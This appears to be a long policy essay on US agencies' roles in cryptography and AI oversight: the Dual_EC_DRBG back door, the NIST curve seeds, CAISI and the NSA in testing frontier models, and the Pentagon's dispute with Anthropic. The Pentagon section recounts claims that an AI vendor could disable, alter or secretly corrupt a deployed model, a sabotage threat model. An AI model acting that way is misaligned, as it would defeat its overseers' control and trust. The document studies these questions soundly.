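The *x*-coordinate of *rP* is the generator's next state. With a little more output, the eavesdropper can tell which guess was right and from then on predict everything the generator produces. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page on the flaw, 32 bytes of output are enough. Software may reveal that much in random numbers it sends openly.

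A suitable *e* always exists on these curves, but nobody knows a practical way to find it from *P* and *Q* alone. However, whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number first and used it to calculate one point from the other, and the points would look no different from random ones. NIST acknowledged in slides from December 2013 that *P* and *Q* ultimately came from the generator's designers at the NSA.

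### The warnings NIST received

NIST and the NSA had worked on the generator in X9, a standards committee for the financial industry whose discussions were largely closed to the public. In October 2004, NIST staff asked where the points came from. A company called Cygnacom replied that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005, members of X9, including NIST, knew that a back door was possible.

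In 2006 researchers found another problem, a slight bias in the generator's output. Dropping more bits from each output would have fixed it, but the NSA said this was unnecessary and NIST agreed. The fix would also have made the back door impractical, because an eavesdropper would have had to guess many more missing bits. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the reviewers in 2014, suggested that this might be why the NSA had objected.

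NIST kept the generator partly because the Defense Department already used it. The NSA wanted existing equipment to qualify for government certification and spoke of protecting an existing investment. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and another reviewer, thought this was a weak argument for keeping the NSA's points. Two devices can communicate even if they generate random numbers differently, so NIST could have certified products with other points without disrupting the old ones. The standard let companies generate their own points but discouraged it, and a product still had to include the NSA's points to be certified.

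Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft drew public attention to the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed that a back door was possible but did not show that anyone had one. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought their finding to a wider audience that November. NIST replied that it had no plans to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers.

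This reply was probably sincere, but a lack of evidence meant little when the NSA would not explain where the points came from. NIST staff later told the reviewers that they had asked whether the generator contained a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could contain one. The worked example in the first section shows why the second question is better. The loss from leaving out a harmless generator, *D*, was small because the standard contained three others. The threshold *D* / (*D* + *H*) was therefore low, so even a modest chance of a trapdoor justified removing the generator.

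### What the 2013 leaks added

In September 2013, news organizations reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, summarize the reports, which described an NSA programme that cost $250 million a year. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into encryption systems and influencing technical standards. The reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. (Daniel Bernstein is the same cryptographer who had sued over the export rules in the 1990s.)

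Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. RSA, which had made it the default in its widely used BSAFE software, also warned developers to avoid it, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. More than 50 certified products included the generator, although many may never have used it.

Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA held the secret number. Felten thought a back door highly likely, and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, thought it almost certain. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of deliberate sabotage in NIST's account. Felten and Rivest have the stronger case, because the leaks described a programme with this purpose, and the NSA had refused to explain the points and opposed a simple fix.

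Even a back door meant only for the NSA would have endangered other users, because their security depended on the agency keeping one number secret for as long as anyone used the generator. American companies also risked losing foreign customers, who could not know which other standards the NSA had influenced.

### The outside review of NIST

NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked for an outside review because cryptographers suspected that someone had deliberately weakened a standard. The Visiting Committee chose seven experts, who each wrote a separate report because federal rules on advisory committees did not allow a joint one. The committee drew on all seven reports.

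The reviewers depended heavily on NIST's own account. The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST for release and sent nobody to the main meeting. Felten thought NIST had believed in good faith that the generator had no back door. Ellen Richey, an executive at Visa, found NIST's explanation of its mistakes plausible but could not rule out others. Preneel called NIST negligent but thought he had not seen enough to tell whether the NSA had pressured NIST's staff or NIST had been complicit.

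NIST had no expert on elliptic curves when it adopted the Dual EC generator, and its few cryptographers concentrated on the generators they knew best. Felten concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" when it should have used its own judgment. *Dual EC* (2015), a critical history, goes further and says the NSA had "control" over NIST.

None of the reviewers blamed the clause in the 1989 memorandum that had let the NSA hold up NIST's work. When the agencies revised the memorandum in 2010, they dropped the provision for blocking action during a dispute but still required a joint group to review new techniques before the public saw them. The NSA does not seem to have needed a veto for Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST could legally refuse the generator but lacked the expertise to do so confidently.

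In February 2015, NIST (2015) reported on what it had done about the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | NIST's response |
|---|---|
| Hire more cryptographers | Put an extra $6 million into cryptography and related security work |
| Be able to reject the NSA's advice, and seek changes to the consultation requirement if it gets in the way | Started to revise the agreement with the NSA, but did not propose to end consultation |
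| Develop standards more openly | Promised to disclose all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it |
| Remove Dual_EC_DRBG | Took it out of the draft standard in April 2014 |
| Generate new elliptic curves in public | Started to re-evaluate the existing curves and planned a workshop |

NIST also proposed to withdraw several outdated standards, among them the one for the Clipper chip, 21 years after approving it.

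Some reviewers had wanted further changes. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether any other standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knew, but NIST did not take up this proposal in its response. Preneel thought that ideally the law would no longer require NIST to coordinate with the NSA.

Under Richey's proposal, NIST would have kept the NSA's help but treated the agency as an adviser with a conflict of interest. NIST would have disclosed which parts of a standard the NSA had contributed, had someone else check them, and perhaps excluded the NSA from the final decision on them. This seems the most practical approach, but someone competent would still have to do the checking. The Visiting Committee's chairman doubted that NIST had the resources to meet all the demands on it, and called the task "mission impossible",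 according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

### Whether to split the NSA

In December 2013, a review group that President Barack Obama had appointed after the leaks recommended moving most of the NSA's defensive work into a separate agency within the Defense Department. NIST could then have taken advice from specialists whose employer did not also benefit from weak encryption.

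The main argument against moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency was that attack and defense draw on the same knowledge. People who know how to break ciphers have the knowledge to strengthen them, as the NSA's work on the Data Encryption Standard had shown. A separate agency might have fallen behind on the latest attacks, or struggled to recruit the few people who understood them.

Obama did not order the split. In 2016 the NSA instead announced that it would merge its defensive and intelligence directorates into a single operations directorate. In 2019 it set up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which made its defensive work more visible but kept that work under the same director. The outcome fits the theory of bureaucratic politics, since an agency that values its autonomy would be expected to resist losing half its mission. It was also Obama's choice, because he received the recommendation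 and left the agency intact.

### The mystery of the elliptic-curve seeds

Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that Dual_EC_DRBG made people more suspicious of another NSA contribution. In 2000, NIST had added elliptic curves to its Digital Signature Standard and recommended 15 that the NSA had generated. These became some of the most widely used curves on the internet.

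The NSA had generated most of the curves by starting with an arbitrary number called a seed. It scrambled the seed with a public method, used the result to define a curve, and rejected the curve if it failed certain tests. The scrambling prevented the agency from choosing a curve and working back to a seed. But if the NSA secretly knew of a weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. The standard gave the seeds without explaining them, and NIST could not say how many the NSA had tried.

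The reviewers disagreed in 2014 about how worrying this was. Preneel wrote that most experts did not believe the curves had a back door. Rivest thought it prudent to assume the worst and replace them.

The best available explanation for the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves was a story, recounted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence, something like a request for a pay rise for himself and a colleague. Neither man could remember the exact words. In 2023, after Solinas had died, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a prize for finding them.

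In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the joke. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random number function started with the time on a computer's clock, rather than from a secret sentence.

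In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with a separate program. The program takes the time in seconds, generates 20 bytes at a time from it, and tries each group as a seed. The seed for P-256, one of the curves, was the 1,842nd group generated from a clock reading on August 16, 1997.

The discovery greatly limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the curves. If the agency had been free to choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it would have had about a billion choices, or 2^30. This rules out a method Bernstein and Lange had described for targeting a hypothetical group of weak curves, because that method required 2^70 choices, about a trillion times as many.

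With a billion choices, the NSA could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in a million. Such a weakness is doubtful, because cryptographers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding one, and a flaw that common would be hard to miss. The procedure also produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and this difference remains unexplained. Valsorda allowed for it by assuming 16 candidates for each clock reading, and still found that the NSA would have had too little freedom to plant a back door that only it could use.

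The suspicion had done some harm by then. Valsorda writes that it damaged confidence in sound encryption, and *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) makes a similar point about public trust. The harm was probably greatest among non-specialists, since Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves. The answer also came late, when methods that can resist quantum computers were about to replace the curves.

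The NSA deliberately withheld the origin of the Dual_EC_DRBG points, whereas the people who made the curve seeds apparently forgot how they had done it and kept no usable record. In both cases, outsiders saw an unexplained number from an intelligence agency and could not reliably tell which one was dangerous. Felten had pointed out that NIST could have avoided both problems with little effort by generating the numbers itself in a public procedure. A public procedure would not work for material that has to stay secret, such as classified AI benchmarks.

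Public review also misses flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new American signature standard, after experts had examined it for two years. But HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day. By contrast, NIST took more than six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning to advise against Dual_EC_DRBG.

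## Who tests frontier AI models in the United States, 2023 to June 2026

In November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, within NIST. This gave NIST, which had struggled to check the NSA's work on cryptography, responsibility for checking the work of AI companies.

An executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were building advanced models and to share their test results with Commerce, according to a Washington Post story quoted in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). CAISI still needed a company's consent to run its own tests on a model. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements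 gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

In October 2024 a White House memorandum divided testing by type of risk and by whether the tests were classified. CAISI would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up hacking. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI would jointly plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

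The memorandum made CAISI the companies' main contact in the government and required other agencies to send it their test results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would inform the developer and pass on recommendations. But the memorandum set no threshold for unacceptable capability, and it gave nobody the power to delay a release. CAISI also had no say over models that the government wanted for its own national security work. The agencies concerned would test those themselves.

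In 2024, CAISI set up an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members are specialists from across the government who regularly give feedback on CAISI's work, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In a joint group that NIST and the NSA set up in 1989, the NSA's members could hold up NIST's projects. NIST does not describe TRAINS members as having that power.

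Every deadline for the new tests fell after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day but left the 2024 memorandum in force for more than 16 months. In June 2025 the administration removed "safety" from the centre's name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that national security had been a disguise for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

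After the name change, CAISI remained the industry's main contact and continued to test models for national security risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This continuity suggests that presidents alone do not determine who tests AI, because a new president who had campaigned against Biden's approach might have been expected to move the work or end it.

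Some officials were already considering other agencies for the testing. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks. This account comes from *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government.

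### Mythos and CAISI's four-day director

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to a limited group of organizations, many of which ran critical infrastructure (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*).

The announcement narrowed the government's debate about AI risk largely to hacking. It also brought in the Treasury, which had not been a leader on AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial companies, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, so the agency was a customer for such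 models as well as a possible evaluator of them.

Later that month Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Accounts of the change differ. Mitchell, citing unnamed sources, wrote that the department picked Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that Burns was ousted four days into his tenure.

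If the Post's account is right, the White House overruled Commerce's choice of who would run its tests because of where he had worked before. The missions of Commerce and the NSA had little to do with the decision. Krasner stressed this presidential power over appointments.

### The deleted announcement

In early May the administration was considering several plans. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that one of them would make the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. ONCD, the White House cyber office, had met technology companies and trade groups the week before.

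The next day CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allowed it to test their models before release, including in classified environments. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none.

The announcement disappeared from the department's website on Friday of that week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message the following Monday. The link later led to CAISI's site.

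The page's disappearance is documented, but the explanation for it comes from anonymous sources. The Post's sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). One person told Axios that CAISI had been told to remove the page while the White House worked out an executive order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*). The White House probably did not want Commerce to appear to have settled an open question. The deletion does not seem to have ended the agreements, since CSIS still counted all three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among CAISI's partners in June.

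### The "knife fight" over testing

Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that ONCD had proposed a large centre for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials opposed the plan, and one person called the struggle a "knife fight". The article relied on anonymous sources describing a proposal that was not yet public.

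Commerce argued mainly that CAISI had the experience, with a working evaluation system, staff with advanced degrees in AI, and agreements with the companies. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* adds that officials feared companies would stop volunteering their models to an intelligence agency, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. The article does not name these officials, and its description of the draft order does not match the leaked text, so it is weaker evidence of what Commerce thought. The worry is reasonable, though, given how the 2013 leaks damaged foreign trust in American encryption. OpenAI also argued publicly for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency, according to Horizon.

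Security officials could reply that the immediate danger was hacking, which the intelligence agencies understood better. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, notes that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills that some security agencies had. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking. He also wanted Commerce to have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). An agency can have early access without running the evaluations, so the need for early access does not by itself support ONCD's plan.

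Uren accepted that the intelligence agencies should help with testing but objected to putting them in charge of all of it. AI companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty. This objection applies to any single agency, including CAISI, and the 2024 memorandum had dealt with it by dividing the work among agencies.

Another group of officials and advisers wanted as little government review as possible. They included David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House AI adviser in March but still had influence with Trump, and Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council. They seem to have cared less about which agency ran the tests than about how long the tests took and whether companies could refuse them. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China catch up, and that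 a voluntary system could become compulsory.

The last of these fears had some basis. One source told the Post that some intelligence officials and others wanted mandatory testing. In the week of CAISI's announcement, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested testing models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". Hassett was Baasch's superior, yet they leaned toward opposite positions, which Miles's law would not predict.

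Bessent does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The Treasury is a civilian department, but he pressed harder than most officials for action because he worried about banks and critical infrastructure. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to a high value of *H*, the damage from releasing a harmful model. Bessent thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly, according to Politico reporting summarized in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). By mid-June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

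ONCD's proposal would have put the new centre in another office, so it is also hard to explain simply as an attempt to expand ONCD's own remit. ONCD had about 85 employees and little authority of its own, so it could hardly have run the tests itself. Its influence depended on the president's confidence and on allies elsewhere in government.

### From the May draft to the signed order

ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order. On May 20, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order would ask companies to share their models at least 90 days before public release. In *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) cited five anonymous sources who described a voluntary review by both security and civilian agencies. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the order would not settle what should happen if reviewers found a model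 dangerous.

Trump planned to sign the order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Press accounts attributed the cancellation to a call from Sacks, and some also mentioned calls from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Trump's public explanation matches Sacks's argument, but it does not show that Sacks changed Trump's mind. Another report said the White House was unhappy that some leading chief executives could not attend.

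On June 2 Trump signed a revised version in private. A comparison of the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces, with the final text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows how little had changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called them nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences:

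- The government would get access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14.
- The draft had the drafters of the testing framework consult the director of NIST. The signed order had them consult the secretary of commerce, "through" the director of NIST.

The second change gave Lutnick a formal role in the process but no new decision-making power. NIST had been on the list from the start.

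The shorter window matters more in practice. Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had released six models in a recent three-month period. If each had undergone a 90-day review, the government would have been reviewing about six models at a time, compared with about two under 30-day reviews. Companies would wait less, but testers would have a third of the time to find a hidden ability.

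Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Sacks had secured the shorter window and a voluntary framework, and that he and Baasch had pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. However, the leaked draft was already voluntary and contained the same licensing clause, word for word. Sacks may have won those points before May 21, but the delay gained him only the shorter window.

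Observers disagreed about who had won. CSIS saw the order as proof that opponents of regulation still dominated the White House, and the cut to 30 days as a likely compromise with officials worried about security. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. Cooksey explains the delay better, but CSIS is right about the order as a whole, since compliance was voluntary even under the May draft.

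Trump's intervention did not change the NSA's role. The clause that gives its director the decisive judgment is the same in both versions. This fits the division of labour that Monten and Bennett found in an earlier case, where the president decided whether to act and lower-level officials shaped the options.

### Who leads, who is consulted and who decides

Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, gives agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for access to models. It calls the Defense Department the Department of War, the administration's name for it.

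| Role in Section 3 | Officials |
|---|---|
| Lead the work on the benchmark and the framework | The treasury secretary; the defense secretary, through the NSA director; the homeland security secretary, through the director of CISA |
| Give advice on that work | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science and technology adviser; the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
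| Decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director |
| Give advice on that decision | The national cyber director; the science and technology adviser; the director of CISA; other Defense Department officials |

The last row omits Commerce, which had run the government's main testing programme since 2023, and the Treasury, which helps lead the rest of the work. The order neither requires nor forbids the NSA director to consult them.

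The order leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. It tells agencies to "determine the threshold" at which a model is covered, then says the director makes "such a determination". Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Horizon takes it to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. A later clause lets companies ask "the Federal Government" whether a model does, but does not name an agency. On either reading, the director sets the threshold that triggers the rest of the process.

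The NSA's main partners had less to contribute. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Treasury was new to AI testing, and a technology industry source asked Axios why it was helping to lead the work of finding and fixing software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually led. The NSA had both the specialists and the final decision, so it probably had more practical influence than the other two, although all three were listed as equal leaders.

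The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model dangerous only in biology would not count as a covered frontier model. The benchmark is also classified. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

Access is also narrower than some reports suggested. The text allows it up to 30 days before a company releases the model to other "trusted partners", whereas Breaking Defense (2026) described it as 30 days before publication. The government and the company choose these partners together, and they could include banks or power companies that need time to repair their systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the voluntary process but warned that choosing partners based on a secret test would let officials favour some companies over others.

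The order adds no new power to stop a model's release, but its licensing clause covers only Section 3 and does not change other laws. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

The NSA's expertise explains its selection at least as well as its mission does. It was an obvious agency to write the test once officials had decided to test only for hacking, and to do so in secret. If a different danger had alarmed them, they might have chosen another agency. Horizon suggests that an AI model with a comparable effect on biology would give other agencies the leading role, perhaps including the Energy Department's laboratories.

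The order does not mention CAISI. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that its absence was "hard to ignore". The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about the omission and was as quiet in public as it had been during the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

### What NSPM-11 replaced

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Its third section also "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum-25, which Biden issued in October 2024 (summarized in the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*). This removed the formal basis for dividing testing among CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department.

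NSPM-11 did not replace that division with a similar one. It told the NSA's AI Security Center, the defense and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint exercises that attack AI systems to find weaknesses. It also gave the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The memorandum is not addressed to Commerce and gives it no task.

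| | October 2024 memorandum | Executive order and NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' main contact | CAISI | Not specified |
| Tests of hacking ability | CAISI for unclassified tests, the NSA for classified ones | A classified benchmark from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Biological and chemical tests | CAISI for unclassified tests; CAISI, Energy and Homeland Security plan classified ones | No specific assignment |
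| Nuclear tests | Energy | No specific assignment |
| Threshold | None | The NSA director decides |
| Test results | Agencies send them to CAISI within 30 days | Agencies share cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Testing could continue despite the gaps in the right-hand column. Neither document bars CAISI from testing models, and the Energy Department kept its laboratories and its nuclear expertise. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could assign further work. CAISI could still rely on its agreements with companies, Lutnick's designation of it as their main contact, and the administration's AI Action Plan. But the presidential instruction that had required the NSA to share its results was gone, and a commerce secretary cannot order the agency to share them.

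## Two departments restrict Anthropic, 2026

The export order of June 2026 was the second federal action against Anthropic in four months. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models without limits. In the June order, the Commerce Department restricted two newer models because it feared that users could get around the limits Anthropic had built into them. Both departments cited national security, but they had opposite objections to the company's limits.

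### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 without recording any concern about the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

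In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that operate without human involvement. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in either use, WFMD reported. If that was true, the dispute was mainly about who could set limits, and much less about what the military planned to do.

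The Pentagon had a serious argument. Armed forces must know that a product they rely on in combat will work, and elected officials, not suppliers, are supposed to decide which military operations are acceptable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a conservative policy institute, Thayer (2026) objected to a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeping control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Few commanders would accept this. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have solved the problem.

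On February 24 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He formally labeled the company a risk on March 3. According to the National Law Review, the government had never before applied this label to an American technology company.

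### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on sensitive military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
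| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on September 25, 2026 |

The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports linked that episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

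In the California case, undisputed evidence contradicted the claim about disabling Claude by showing that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each update is a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. But they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so their case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the government could trust the company.

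Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in § 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with it. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought the message made little sense if Michael believed the company was an unacceptable threat. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

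The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court contrasted the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch but considered this irrelevant, because the military would need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape how each one behaved.

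Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the law, "manipulate" appears near "sabotage", and she took this to mean that Congress was concerned with deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and being officially labeled a security threat.

The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech had caused its punishment. The D.C. Circuit's majority said the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin observed that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and had mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. Hegseth's announcement also accused the company of "arrogance". The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years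 without losing business. But it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work. Lin's explanation, that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, is more convincing there.

Both rulings were in force in late November. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it could not revive the broader measures that Lin had blocked. On October 13, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would grant it, because the court had overturned rulings in the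 executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

### The agencies that kept working with Anthropic

Civilian agencies at first followed President Trump's order. The Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude within days, and several Commerce offices removed it from their systems. Many cited the order, but none seems to have concluded on its own that Claude was dangerous.

This began to change after Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. According to news reports in the court record, NASA, like the NSA, had begun to deploy the model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies' use of it. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together.

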